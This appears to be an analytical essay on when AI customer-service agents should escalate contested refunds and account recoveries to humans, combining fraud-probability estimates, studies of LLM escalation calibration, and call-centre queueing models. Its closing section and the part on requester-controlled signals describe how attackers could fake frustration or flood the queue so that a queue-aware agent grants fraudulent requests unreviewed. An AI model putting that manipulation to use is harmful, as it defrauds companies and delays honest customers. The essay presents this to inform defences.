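The agent's confidence in its own answer is the easiest estimate to obtain and probably the worst. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) uses confidence for a different kind of escalation, from a small model to a larger one. The small model keeps updating its estimate of whether it will complete the task, and hands over when continuing no longer seems worthwhile. The paper warns that "a model can be confidently wrong". When a request is contested, the agent may also understand the policy correctly but be wrong about the customer. For example, an agent that believes a passenger's false claim to be insured can be highly confident that the passenger deserves a refund, because the policy grants refunds to insured passengers.

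A separate classifier, trained on past cases to detect illegitimate requests, estimates the right quantity, but its output must still be adjusted for how rare attackers are. In the earlier example, five of a hundred contested requests came from attackers, and a test flagged all five and one in ten of the 95 honest requests. Among the flagged requests, p is 5/14.5, or about 0.34. This is well inside the band for the illustrative refund, so the agent should ask a human about the flagged requests.

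Account history helps to distinguish an opportunist who has made many damage claims from a customer who has never made one. It is much less useful against an impostor, who benefits from the real owner's good record. The type of action also matters, because attackers presumably prefer profitable ones. A request to send money to a new destination should therefore start with a higher estimated probability of being an attack than a request to exchange a shirt for a larger size.

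Such estimates may be good enough for a refund, where the lower edge is 0.05. They are much harder to use for account recovery, where the lower edge is 0.002. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 500 requests in an apparently safe group come from impostors, a company would have to investigate about 1,500 of them and find no impostors. Even that result would cover only the requests received so far.

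### How well language models judge when to ask

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It tested eight models on tasks such as predicting whether a lender had approved a loan or whether a hotel guest would cancel. Each model first made a prediction using a statistical hint, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a human. The study varied the accuracy stated in the hint and found the level at which each model escalated half the time.

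These implicit thresholds varied widely. GPT-5-mini's was 53%, so it tended to act when it was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The smaller GPT-5-nano's was 91%. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B had fitted thresholds above 100%, which means they would escalate more than half the time even with a perfect hint. Neither model size nor model family predicted the threshold.

The correct confidence threshold in this set-up is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of escalating to the cost of an error. In the refund example, wrongly granting and wrongly refusing have different costs, so the agent should be 95% sure before granting and 87.5% sure before refusing. None of the eight models reliably applied such thresholds unprompted.

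The models' estimates of their own accuracy were also poor. They were too high in 66% of the combinations of model and condition, and an accurate average could hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but they were as much as 38 percentage points too low on loans and 27 points too high on judging toxic comments.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in either direction raises the expected cost. An agent that always underestimates p by 0.05 would grant the example refund up to a true p of 0.10, where the expected loss is $20, twice the cost of asking. In account recovery, an agent that underestimates p by one percentage point would let through requests with an expected loss of up to $60.

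The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as an escalation, and let them reason longer. The table shows the share of escalation decisions that were correct given that ratio.

| What the model had besides the hint | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| The cost of an error | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
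| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Further training worked better still. Once trained to write out the cost calculation, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice almost every time, including on a type of task it had not trained on. Without the hint, however, it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with that. It was then right only 48% to 68% of the time when errors were four times as costly as escalations. Ordinary software can do the arithmetic without any training, so the company should put its effort into estimating p.

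These were mostly small models that newer ones have since overtaken, and nobody in the tests was lying. The results are more a reason to test one's own agent than a forecast of how a current one will behave.

Other tests suggest that the problem extends beyond prediction tasks. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withholds information that an agent needs and measures whether the agent asks for it. Its score penalises needless questions as well as failures to ask necessary ones, since using an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand. The paper reports that agents rarely ask at the right time. A customer's lie may be harder for an agent to handle than missing information, because it gives the agent no obvious reason to ask.

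Models can make mistakes even when the escalation rule is definite. In one *SCOPE* task, models read customer-support conversations and judged whether the agent had followed a written rule to escalate when the customer has raised the same unresolved problem at least three times, in whatever words. GPT-5.5 judged correctly in 89% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 78%. The small model GPT-5.4-nano was correct in 56% of cases when given the rule as text, and in 82% when software broke the rule into narrow questions for the model and combined the answers in code. Checking transcripts, as these models did, is probably easier than applying the rule while a customer argues.

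### Signals that the requester controls

Much of the evidence about p comes from the requester, and an attacker can choose the story, the tone and the apparent urgency. The monitoring software that Wang and colleagues studied on Taobao escalated some chats because it detected frustration or scepticism. This is a reasonable way to find honest customers who need help, but a requester can act frustrated to reach a human or stay cheerful to avoid human scrutiny.

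Attackers can also fake some signals outside the conversation. In the Meta case, outsiders could imitate the real owner's expected location. Independent verification is much harder to manipulate, so a company should give it more weight than anything in the chat. This holds even if signals in the chat predicted fraud better in past data, because the attackers in those data did not yet have a reason to avoid giving those signals.

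The harm from a steered signal depends heavily on L. The earlier test flagged all five attackers in a hundred. If four of them learn to avoid it, the unflagged group contains four attackers and about 85 honest customers, so its true p is about 0.045, although the company still believes it is zero. Granting all these requests then costs about $9 each on average for the illustrative refund, still slightly less than asking a human, but about $223 each for account recovery with L = $5,000.

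An agent can decide small refunds by estimating p, the probability that the requester is an impostor, but account recovery is better handled by a fixed rule that always requires a second proof or a human decision. That rule burdens honest users, but at $10 a request it costs less than granting every account recovery once more than one request in 500 comes from an impostor. For a $200 refund with a p of 0.01, the same rule would cost $10 to prevent an expected loss of $2.

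Fixed rules can take several forms, depending on the action:

- The agent has no means of doing it at all, such as sending a password reset link to an address that is not on the account.
- The agent can do it only after independent verification, such as changing login details.
- The agent can prepare it, but a supervisor must approve it, such as a refund above a set amount or an action that the company cannot reverse.

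A low p should never override these rules. If it could, an attacker would need to fool only the estimate, and the check would add no protection where it matters most. The software should therefore apply the fixed rules first and use the escalation band only for the requests that remain. It should also keep count across requests, since a limit on single refunds does little if the same account can receive ten smaller ones.

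Fixed rules will turn away some honest owners. A company can allow supervisors to make exceptions, but the rule should state what evidence justifies one, such as an identity document checked through a separate secure process. If a supervisor can waive the check because the story is persuasive, an attacker only has to persuade the supervisor instead of the agent.

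## Staffing and waiting: what one more escalation costs

In the refund example, asking a human had a fixed cost, c, of $10. In practice, c depends on how busy the supervisors are, and it can more than quadruple when the AI agent escalates a slightly larger share of its conversations.

### The Erlang C model

Call centres usually calculate waiting times with a formula called Erlang C, after the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang. As Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum explain in *Telephone Call Centers*, a 2003 review of research on the subject, the formula rests on several assumptions:

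- Requests arrive independently of one another, at a constant average rate.
- Handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short cases and a few very long ones.
- Any worker can take any request, and they take them in order of arrival.
- Nobody gets a busy signal, gives up waiting or comes back later with the same problem.
- The arrival rate stays the same for long enough that the queue settles into a steady state.

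A hypothetical company has an AI agent that handles 1,000 contacts an hour and escalates 10% of them. Each escalation takes six minutes on average, and 12 supervisors are on duty.

The first step is to calculate the offered load, R. A hundred escalations an hour, each taking a tenth of an hour, give R = 10. On average, ten of the N = 12 supervisors are therefore busy, so utilisation is 83%.

The second step is the probability that all 12 are busy when a request arrives, so that the customer has to wait. It is

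C = A/(A + B), where

A = (R^N/N!) × N/(N − R) and

B = 1 + R + R²/2! + … + R^(N−1)/(N−1)!

Each term in B is the relative weight of having a particular number of supervisors busy, from 0 to 11, and A is the total weight of all cases in which no supervisor is free. Here A is about 12,526 and B is about 15,348, so C is 0.45.

While all 12 supervisors are busy, they finish 120 requests an hour and 100 new ones arrive, so the queue shrinks by an average of 20 requests an hour. Customers who have to wait therefore wait an average of one-twentieth of an hour, or three minutes. Since 45% of customers wait, the mean wait across all customers is 0.45 × 3 minutes, or about 81 seconds.

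The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of escalations and supervisors.

| Escalations an hour | Supervisors | Utilisation | Chance of waiting | Mean wait | Total waiting per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 83% | 45% | 81 seconds | 135 minutes |
| 105 | 12 | 88% | 56% | 2 min 15 s | 237 minutes |
| 115 | 12 | 96% | 84% | 10 minutes | 1,158 minutes |
| 120 | 12 | 100% | – | no steady state | – |
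| 115 | 13 | 88% | 58% | 2 min 19 s | 266 minutes |
| 115 | 14 | 82% | 39% | 56 seconds | 106 minutes |

If the agent escalates 11.5% of contacts instead of 10%, the mean wait rises from 81 seconds to about ten minutes, and the share of customers who wait longer than ten minutes rises from 1.6% to 36%. At 12%, escalations arrive as fast as the supervisors can handle them, and the queue keeps growing.

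Harder cases have the same effect as more cases. If escalations stayed at 100 but average handling time rose from 6 minutes to 7.2, the load would again be 12.

Real queues behave much as the formula predicts. In Gans and colleagues' data covering 3,867 hours at a small call centre in 1999, the average wait rose slowly at first and then steeply as utilisation increased.

Two of the assumptions are especially questionable when requests are contested. The first is that handling times follow an exponential distribution, which may understate how much they vary. If nine in ten escalations are quick approvals averaging 4 minutes and the tenth is a dispute averaging 24, the overall average is still 6 minutes, but a standard correction for variability roughly doubles the mean wait, from 81 seconds to about 2 minutes and 40 seconds.

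The other weak point is the assumption of a steady state. At 115 escalations an hour, a queue that starts empty would take many hours to reach the ten-minute average wait. A single hour at that rate therefore causes less delay than the table shows, although the backlog will delay customers who arrive after the rush.

### The marginal delay cost

The last column of the table shows how much waiting each additional escalation adds. When escalations rise from 100 to 105 an hour, total waiting rises by 102 minutes, or about 20 minutes per extra escalation. From 105 to 115, it rises by 921 minutes, or about 92 minutes per extra escalation. If a minute of a customer's time is worth $0.50, each extra escalation costs about $10 in delay in the lower range and $46 in the upper one.

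Most of this falls on other people. If λ is the number of escalations an hour and W the mean wait, total waiting is λW, and one more escalation increases it by

W + λ × (the increase in W).

The first term is the new customer's own wait and the second is the delay to everyone else. Between 100 and 105 escalations, the new customer's own wait makes up about two of the 20 minutes. A company that measured only how long escalated customers wait would estimate the cost of another escalation at about $1, a tenth of the true figure. The rest is hard to see because it is spread thinly over everyone who arrives before the queue next empties, which seldom happens at high utilisation.

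This calculation leaves out supervisors' wages because the company has already set the roster and pays the same whether or not the extra request arrives. The $10 therefore matches c in the refund example. At $46, the escalation band for that refund would be much narrower.

The same arithmetic applies to avoided escalations. If a better lookup tool removed ten needless escalations an hour from a queue of 115, it would save $461 an hour in waiting, but almost nothing at 2 a.m., when plenty of supervisors are idle.

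Adding supervisors also lowers the cost. At 115 escalations, a thirteenth supervisor saves customers 892 minutes of waiting each hour, worth $446. A fourteenth saves another $80 and a fifteenth $29, so a company that pays supervisors $30 an hour would stop at 14. With 14 on duty, the next five escalations would cost only about $7 each in delay.

All of these amounts are proportional to the assumed $0.50 a minute, which is too high for requests that don't need a live answer. A customer who has to stay in the chat loses the whole wait, but one who will get an email tomorrow about a disputed refund can do other things in the meantime. Gans and colleagues cite email as work that can keep a centre's staff busy almost all the time. Moving suitable disputes to email reduces the cost of delay but not the offered load, so the company still needs enough people to handle them all.

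### Square-root staffing

Long before there were computers to evaluate Erlang C, telephone companies used a simpler rule, and the Copenhagen Telephone Company was already using a version of it in 1913. The number of workers should be

N = R + β√R,

where β sets the quality of service. The square root appears because, with unlimited staff, the number of workers busy at any moment would average R and typically vary by about √R in either direction. The β√R extra workers are there to absorb this variation.

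For the illustrative company, √R is about 3.2, so 12 supervisors correspond to a β of 0.63. A company ten times as large, with a load of 100, would need only six or seven spare supervisors for about the same chance of waiting, rather than the 20 it would have if spare staff grew in proportion to load. Customers who had to wait would wait about a third as long.

Gans and colleagues describe a large US health insurer whose 12 call centres kept their staff busy 91% of the time, yet about 60% of callers got through immediately and the average wait was 31 seconds. Its scale made this possible, and a company with a dozen supervisors could not keep them that busy without making its customers wait far longer.

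The right β depends on r, the hourly cost of a waiting customer divided by the hourly cost of a worker. For r below 10, a good approximation is

β = √(r/(1 + r(√(π/2) − 1))).

At $0.50 a minute, a waiting customer costs $30 an hour. If a supervisor also costs $30 an hour, r is 1 and β is 0.89, which gives 12.8 supervisors for 100 escalations an hour and 14.5 for 115. Using the exact formula to compare whole numbers of supervisors gives 13 and 14. The company was therefore one supervisor short before its escalations increased.

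If waiting were ten times as expensive relative to staff, β would rise only to 1.68, so a manager who is unsure whether a customer's minute is worth $0.30 or $0.80 can still choose a sensible number of supervisors.

The rule also shows that specialisation lengthens waits. Suppose the company splits its 12 supervisors into two teams of six, say one for refunds and one for account recovery, and each team receives half the load. The mean wait rises from 81 seconds to about three and a half minutes, because a customer may now wait for one team while members of the other are idle. Specialists may be worth the longer wait if they are much better at detecting impostors, but otherwise it would be better to train all 12 for both.

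### Customers who give up

Erlang C assumes that customers never hang up. In a related model, Erlang A, each customer has limited patience. Even a few hang-ups make a large difference to waiting times, because customers leave when the queue is long.

Gans and colleagues fitted this model to a busy half-hour at the insurer's centre in Charlotte, which had 223 people working. They estimated from the figures that callers would wait an average of 30 minutes before giving up. A model without abandonment would have had the staff working more than 100% of the time. With two more workers, that model would have been stable, but it would have predicted an average wait of nearly seven minutes, about ten times too long. The review recommends Erlang A as the standard for this reason, and because managers often complain that planning software built on Erlang C overestimates how many people they need.

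With the same 30-minute patience, customers of the illustrative company wait about 100 seconds on average at 115 escalations and 12 supervisors, instead of ten minutes, and between 5% and 6% of them give up. The queue also has a steady state at 120 escalations, because customers who give up now limit its length.

Most of the cost has moved from waiting to the roughly 6.4 customers an hour who leave without an answer. If all of them were honest and had valid claims, and each loss cost the company the $80 used for a wrongful refusal, their leaving would cost about $510 an hour. Adding about $96 for the remaining waiting brings the total to roughly $606, slightly more than the $579 of waiting in the model without abandonment. The true figure would be lower, because some of those who leave are not entitled to anything, and others will try again and add to the arrivals.

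A short average wait can hide a serious staff shortage. A company should count the customers who leave the queue for a human and find out what happened to their requests.

Longer queues may also raise the proportion of attackers among the people who reach a supervisor, because honest customers have more reason to give up. A customer with a job and a $30 refund at stake has good reason to leave after 20 minutes. Someone trying to take over a valuable account has more to gain by staying, and an automated attacker loses nothing by waiting.

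### When the number of escalations is uncertain

The calculations so far treat the average arrival rate as known, but a company has to set its roster in advance from a forecast. Gans and colleagues warn that a centre planned for 95% utilisation reaches 99.75% if arrivals are 5% higher than forecast.

Forecast errors lengthen the average wait even when the forecast is right on average, because busy days add more waiting than quiet days save. Suppose the illustrative company expects 100 escalations an hour, but the true rate is 85 on half its days and 115 on the other half. With 12 supervisors, Erlang C gives a mean wait of 20 seconds on the quiet days and ten minutes on the busy ones. The average across all customers is nearly six minutes, compared with 81 seconds if every day matched the forecast. Abandonment would make the difference smaller, but more requests would go unanswered.

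An AI agent makes the forecast harder because the number of escalations depends on both how many customers write in and what share of them the agent passes on. That share can change overnight with a new model, a revised instruction or a stricter threshold, and past call volumes do not predict such changes. Attackers can also change the number of escalations, including by flooding the queue. Before releasing a new version of its agent, a company could test it on recent conversations and compare the share it escalates with the current version's, since an increase of 1.5 percentage points is enough to cause the ten-minute wait.

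Harrison and Zeevi (2005), in *A Method for Staffing Large Call Centers Based on Stochastic Fluid Models*, ignore the minute-by-minute bunching of calls that Erlang C accounts for, because they consider uncertainty about the arrival rate much more important. They expect a centre to be clearly overstaffed or clearly understaffed most of the time, even when its managers plan as well as possible. They base this view on conversations with people in the industry and acknowledge that they have no hard evidence for it.

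Staffing is like the decision of a newspaper seller who must buy copies before knowing how many customers will come. In the simplest case, with one type of request and one team, the company adds workers until the cost of one more equals the expected saving from having that person available. An additional supervisor costs $30 an hour and, in an overloaded hour, serves ten customers who would otherwise give up, saving $80 for each. The company should therefore keep adding supervisors until the chance of an overloaded hour falls to 30/800, just under 4%. Even with good planning, this leaves supervisors idle for many hours.

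Flexible capacity lowers that price. Gans and colleagues describe a proposal for a core team that always works and a second group that comes in only when the arrival rate turns out to be high. Koçağa, Armony and Ward (2014), in *Staffing Call Centers with Uncertain Arrival Rates and Co-sourcing*, consider a company that can instead send individual calls to an outside firm for a fee. Using both in-house staff and the outside firm makes sense when an in-house worker is the cheapest way to handle a call and losing the caller costs more than the fee. They propose staffing the in-house team by a square-root rule and sending calls to the outside firm when the system becomes too crowded. This policy performed well in numerical tests even when arrival rates were much less certain than their proof assumes.

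Outside vendors' workers are less useful for contested requests than for ordinary ones because they would need access to customers' records and the authority to grant exceptions. Each additional group with that authority gives an impostor more people to try to deceive.

### One tier or two

If waiting for a human after talking to a machine is so expensive, a company might let customers go straight to a human. Hasija, Pinker and Shumsky (2005) compared the two designs in *Staffing and routing in a two-tier call centre*. They added queues to Shumsky and Pinker's gatekeeper model and looked for the staffing levels and referral rate that minimise the combined cost of staff, customers' waiting and gatekeepers' failed attempts.

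When waiting is expensive, a centre staffed only with experts is better unless the gatekeepers are highly skilled. This makes sense because a referred customer deals with two people and may have to queue for both. Two separate teams also lose some of the benefit of scale, as the two teams of six did.

An AI gatekeeper changes the comparison because it has no queue and is much cheaper than a human one. In the illustrative company, sending all 1,000 contacts to supervisors at six minutes each would create a load of 100 and require about 109 supervisors at a β of 0.89, compared with 13 when the agent resolves 90% of contacts itself. That difference in staffing would make direct access for everyone hard to justify.

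The finding still applies to particular kinds of request. An agent that has to escalate nine out of ten requests for one type of account recovery is not a highly skilled gatekeeper for that type. Most of these customers spend several minutes explaining their request to the agent and then join the human queue anyway. The company could send these requests to a supervisor immediately, with the agent collecting only the account details and the results of any automatic checks.

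Hasija and colleagues also found that a referral rate calculated from a much simpler model, with no random variation, comes very close to the best one. A company can therefore use the costs of success and failure to decide which requests are worth referring, then hire enough staff for the resulting load. However, their model sets the referral rate and the staffing together. If the load rises after the company has fixed its roster, a company using the simple rate will keep referring requests even though each one now costs $46 in delay instead of $10.

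### Commonwealth Bank and Klarna

Two companies became well-known examples of cutting human support too far after introducing AI. Only one clearly reversed a decision to cut service jobs, and both have kept expanding their use of AI.

Commonwealth Bank introduced an AI voice bot to sort incoming calls and announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs. According to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*, the bank justified the cuts by saying that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

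Even if that was true, the figure was a weak basis for the decision. At six minutes each, 2,000 calls a week take 200 hours, about the work of five or six full-time employees. To occupy 45 people, each call would have had to last most of an hour. The bank may have had other reasons for choosing 45, but it could not have derived that number from the call volume alone.

Call volume then rose. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* reports that managers offered overtime and put team leaders on the phones. These are typical responses to a load close to capacity, and both take people away from something else. A team leader answering calls, for instance, is not available to approve difficult exceptions.

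On 21 August the bank reversed the job cuts. In a statement quoted in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (Crozier, 2025), it admitted that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". It let the staff choose between keeping their jobs, moving to other roles and leaving voluntarily. Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error* adds that the Finance Sector Union had pressed for the reversal for weeks, so union pressure may have influenced the bank as much as the queue did.

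The bank was lucky to change its mind within weeks, while it could still offer people their old jobs back. Gans and colleagues note that hiring and training a call-centre worker can take two or three months or more, and that many centres lose over half their staff each year. A company that waits for a long queue before reversing its staff cuts may have that queue for a whole quarter.

By late 2026, Commonwealth Bank was cutting many more jobs, mostly of a different kind. In September, Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reported that the union had counted more than 1,000 cuts that year, including several rounds aimed mainly at technology staff. The bank replied that over 500 of those affected had moved to other roles at the bank. The heads of Australia's four biggest banks then faced two days of questions in parliament about AI and jobs moved overseas,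 according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026). Commonwealth Bank is still automating customer contact. iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* describes the extension of an AI agent that connects customers to the right support.

In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time service agents. Natural attrition had already reduced the company from 5,000 employees to 3,800, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, hoped to shrink it to 2,000, according to Finextra's *Klarna rethinks AI customer service push*.

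In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had led to "lower quality" and that customers should always be able to reach a human. CX Today's *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* reports that many people took this as a retreat from AI. Siemiatkowski rejected that reading, and OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* reports the company's position that AI was getting more of the service work.

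The new human staff fit that account. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes a trial in which people log in and work remotely, as Uber drivers do. The aim was to eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna hired through other firms. Customer Experience Dive adds that Klarna was recruiting some of the new staff from its own customers, and that Siemiatkowski wanted human help to be a "VIP experience" while AI answered the easy questions. Klarna still planned to have fewer employees in the long run.

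Klarna has continued this approach. By early 2026 the company said its assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. In November, Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) announced a personal AI assistant on WhatsApp and iMessage that also handles returns.

Staff who log in when demand is high are a practical way to handle an unpredictable number of escalations, much like the second group in the call-centre proposal. They are probably best suited to helping honest customers with unusual problems. To settle a contested refund or an account recovery, they would need access to other people's accounts and practice in recognising false stories, and someone who works a few hours a week will take longer to get that practice.

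## Escalation rules that respond to the length of the queue

A company can change which requests its AI agent sends to supervisors faster than it can hire more supervisors. Taking up a supervisor's time matters little when supervisors are idle and a lot when 20 customers are waiting, so an agent given the queue length can escalate more in quiet hours and less in busy ones. But attackers can exploit this rule by deliberately lengthening the queue.

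### What a fixed threshold costs

The illustrative company has 12 supervisors and 100 escalations an hour, each lasting six minutes on average. When all 12 are busy, the queue shrinks by about one request every three minutes. One more escalation then adds about 11 minutes to customers' total waiting time, plus three minutes for every request already in the queue.

The table shows the escalation band for the refund with L = $200 and G = $80, assuming this waiting costs $0.50 a minute.

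| State of the queue | Cost of one more escalation | Escalation band |
|---|---|---|
| Six supervisors free | $1.40 | 0.007–0.98 |
| All busy, nobody waiting | $5.60 | 0.03–0.93 |
| 10 waiting | $21 | 0.10–0.74 |
| 20 waiting | $36 | 0.18–0.56 |
| 30 waiting | $51 | 0.25–0.37 |
| 35 waiting | $58 | none |

A company that fixes c at $10 uses the band from 0.05 to 0.875 all day. With six supervisors idle, its agent grants a request with p = 0.04 and accepts an expected loss of $8, although escalating would cost only $1.40. With 20 requests waiting, it escalates a request with p = 0.10, which causes $36 of delay to avoid an expected loss of $20. If the company adjusts its rule, the costs in the lower rows are somewhat too high, because escalating less also helps shrink the queue.

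Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, prove that the best rule compares the expected loss from the AI's answer with the cost of a human review, including the expected increase in all later costs from a longer queue. In one experiment with 50,000 medical exam questions, tracking the queue brought no benefit while the expert could answer each question before the next one arrived. When the expert was slower, a rule that ignored the queue did much worse than one that tracked it.

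*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) mentions that OpenTable, the restaurant-booking company, can adjust the thresholds in its service agents' escalation rules when staffing is tight.

### BACID

In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) designed BACID ("balanced admission control for idiosyncrasy and delay"), a queue-based rule for social media platforms. An AI model decides immediately whether a new post stays up, and a human reviewer may later reverse the decision.

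The model sees only what type of post it is, and a reviewer can see how harmful the post really is. For a given type, let r be the expected loss per period if the model makes the better of its two choices, keeping or removing the post. Let ℓ be the number of periods for which people will view the post. Leaving the decision to the AI then costs rℓ on average. BACID sends the post to a reviewer if

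βrℓ ≥ Q,

where Q is the number of posts of that type already waiting and β converts losses into queue lengths. A free reviewer takes the oldest post from the type with the largest μQ, where μ is the speed at which reviewers handle that type.

The platform doesn't need to forecast arrivals or staffing, because the queue grows whenever reviewers fall behind, and the threshold rises with it. In one simulation, Lykouris and Weng used a mostly harmless type of post and a borderline type, which people could view for up to 500 periods. With the recommended β, BACID would admit a borderline post if at most five others were waiting, but a mostly harmless post only if at most one other was waiting.

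The theoretical results concern regret, which is the extra loss compared with an ideal benchmark. Here the benchmark has the same reviewers but knows future arrivals and staffing, and posts that it sends for review cause no loss while they wait. With K types and a longest viewing time of M periods, BACID's average regret per period is at most of the order of

w√(KM) + K,

where w is the number of periods over which the benchmark can even out busy and quiet spells. Lykouris and Weng also give a setting in which every deterministic rule with a fixed policy has a regret of at least √M/6, so no such rule can avoid the square root.

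They compare this with two simple policies in an example where one post arrives each period and a reviewer can handle half of them. The benchmark reviews half the posts and loses rℓ/2 per period on the rest. An AI-only policy loses rℓ, so its regret is rℓ/2. A human-only policy sends every post to the queue, which grows until most posts lose their audience before anyone reviews them. Its regret is at least rℓ/6. If posts stayed visible four times as long, these figures would quadruple, but BACID's bound would only about double. A fixed threshold is no safer in the worst case, because every post that arrives may fall on the same side of it.

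BACID also did well in the simulation, where its regret stayed close to zero as the number of reviewers repeatedly fell from nine to two. A rule based on the actual arrival rates and staffing in each period, but not on the queue, did much worse.

A harmful post does damage for as long as it stays up, so even a late review prevents some of it. But an attacker who receives a $200 refund can spend it before anyone reviews the decision. BACID's approach of deciding now and reviewing later therefore works much better for provisional refusals, which a supervisor can reverse, than for provisional approvals.

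### UCB-DPP

BACID takes the AI model's effort as given, whereas *Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) lets the company choose how much to spend on its chatbot for each request.

In the model, one request arrives in each time slot and belongs to one of K types. The company spends between 0 and 1 on the chatbot. The chatbot solves the request with probability s at full spending and s/2 at half spending. If it fails, the request joins the human queue for its type. One human works on one queue at a time and finishes a request within a slot with probability μ. The total cost is the chatbot spending plus a penalty r for every request still waiting at the end.

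The company doesn't know s or μ for any type at the start. The policy, called UCB-DPP, estimates them from past results and adds a margin that shrinks as evidence accumulates. This margin favours options that the company has rarely tried. UCB-DPP then spends the full amount on the chatbot if

rsQ ≥ V

and nothing otherwise, where Q is the length of the queue for that type and V is the weight on chatbot spending. The human serves the queue with the largest rμQ.

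The regret of UCB-DPP over T requests is at most on the order of K√(T log T). This grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per request falls towards zero. The proof assumes that, with enough use of the chatbot, the human can keep up with every type of request and have time left over.

Montanari and colleagues tested the policy on five simulated types of request. Without the chatbot, the human would have had about two and a half times as much work as one person could do. With it always on, the human would have been busy 68% of the time. UCB-DPP cost less than keeping the chatbot always on or always off, and less than a version without the added margin.

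The model penalises only the requests that remain at the end, not the time customers wait before being served, so it can allow long queues. With 10,000 requests and V = 100, the value recommended in the proof, the chatbot would switch on for one of the simulated types only when 54 requests of that type were waiting. That might be acceptable for IT tickets, but not for customers in a live chat.

A more serious problem for contested requests is that the model counts every request the chatbot closes as a success and has no penalty for wrongly granting one. A chatbot that gave everyone what they asked for would have a 100% success rate, and the policy would rely on it whenever the queue was long.

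### Two thresholds on failed searches

An agent can also respond to a busy human by looking harder for the answer itself. Wang, Liu and Wang study several AI agents that work for one person, where each agent lacks one fact. An agent can search the company's records, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on that fact. In the tablet case, the missing fact might be whether anyone has used the gift card since the purchase.

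Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the fact. After k failures, the next search succeeds with probability

q(k) = πα(1 − α)^k / (1 − π + π(1 − α)^k),

where π is the initial probability that the fact is in the records, and α is the chance that one search finds it if it is there.

When an agent has no other work left, its best policy has two thresholds on the number of failed searches. One decides when to ask the person, and the other decides when to stop searching while the question is waiting. As long as the person is unavailable, the agent should search again if

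q(k) × (η + w/a) > the cost of a search.

Here η is the cost of the person's time to answer, w is the cost of one period's delay, and a is the probability that the person is available in any period. The average wait for the person is therefore 1/a periods. The agent should keep searching longer when the person is less available.

In one example, w and η are 1, a search costs 0.1, π is 0.6, and α and a are both 0.5. An agent with a waiting question stops after five failed searches. If the person were available in only one period out of ten, it would stop after seven. The agent asks immediately if interrupting the person costs 1.5 or less, after three failures if it costs 8, and after six if it costs 60.

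The agents also have to account for each other, because answering one delays the others. Wang, Liu and Wang estimate this effect by solving the problem exactly for each pair of tasks and adding up the costs that the two impose on each other. In 864 small simulated cases, the resulting policy's cost was on average 0.07% higher than the best possible, and 18% to 31% lower than that of three simple rules for when to ask. In a test with real language models where the person was rarely available and searches were expensive, its cost was on average 11.2% lower than that of a policy that ignored congestion. That average comes from only ten cases, which varied widely.

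This model has an advantage over the other two for contested requests. When humans are scarce, BACID and UCB-DPP leave more decisions to the AI, whereas Wang, Liu and Wang's agents never act on a guess, so a question stays open until a search or a person settles it. An attacker gains nothing from extra searches. But the model assumes that whatever a search finds is true, which is not safe if the record is a document the requester uploaded, or a technician's report that is false, like the one an agent entered for the damaged sofa.

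### An attacker who fills the queue

When c is $10, the agent sends a refund request with p = 0.10 to a human. When c is $46, the agent asks a human only if p is between 0.23 and 0.425, so it grants the same request itself. Because c rises with the length of the queue, anyone who can fill the queue can get requests like this one granted without human review.

In the illustrative company this takes little effort. The agent starts to grant such requests when ten others are waiting. A burst of ten extra escalations would produce that queue for about half an hour, and roughly 20 more an hour, only 2% of the company's contacts, would maintain it. The attacker might need somewhat more, because the agent escalates fewer honest requests as the queue grows, but none of the filler requests has to succeed.

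A flood also harms honest customers whose requests look suspicious. At c = $46, the agent refuses requests with p between 0.425 and 0.875 that a supervisor would otherwise have examined. For account recovery with L = $5,000, the lower edge rises from 0.002 to about 0.009. The fixed rules recommended earlier for account recovery avoid this because they don't depend on c.

The models' guarantees offer little protection, because a flood violates their assumptions:

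- **The mix of requests stays the same.** BACID allows arrival rates to change, but assumes that the share of harmful posts within each type is constant. UCB-DPP assumes that every request comes independently from the same mix of types. Attackers who cause a flood know when to submit their real claims. Suppose ten requests an hour normally have a p of 0.10, so that one of them is illegitimate. If attackers add ten more during the flood, 11 of 20 are illegitimate. Each automatic grant then costs $110 on average, but the company still expects to lose $20.
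- **The human has time to spare.** UCB-DPP's regret bound depends on this, and a large enough flood removes the spare time.
- **Low regret means low losses.** BACID's benchmark faces the same flood with the same reviewers, so a company can do nearly as well as the benchmark and still lose a lot of money.

Serving the longest queue first creates another weakness, since an attacker can draw supervisors to one type of request and commit the fraud with another. Lykouris and Weng give an example of a similar failure without an attacker. Text posts always had a longer queue than videos, so a version of BACID that had to learn how harmful each type was almost certainly never reviewed a video. It left all the videos up, although 95% were harmful. They solve this by forcing some reviews of types that the system knows little about.

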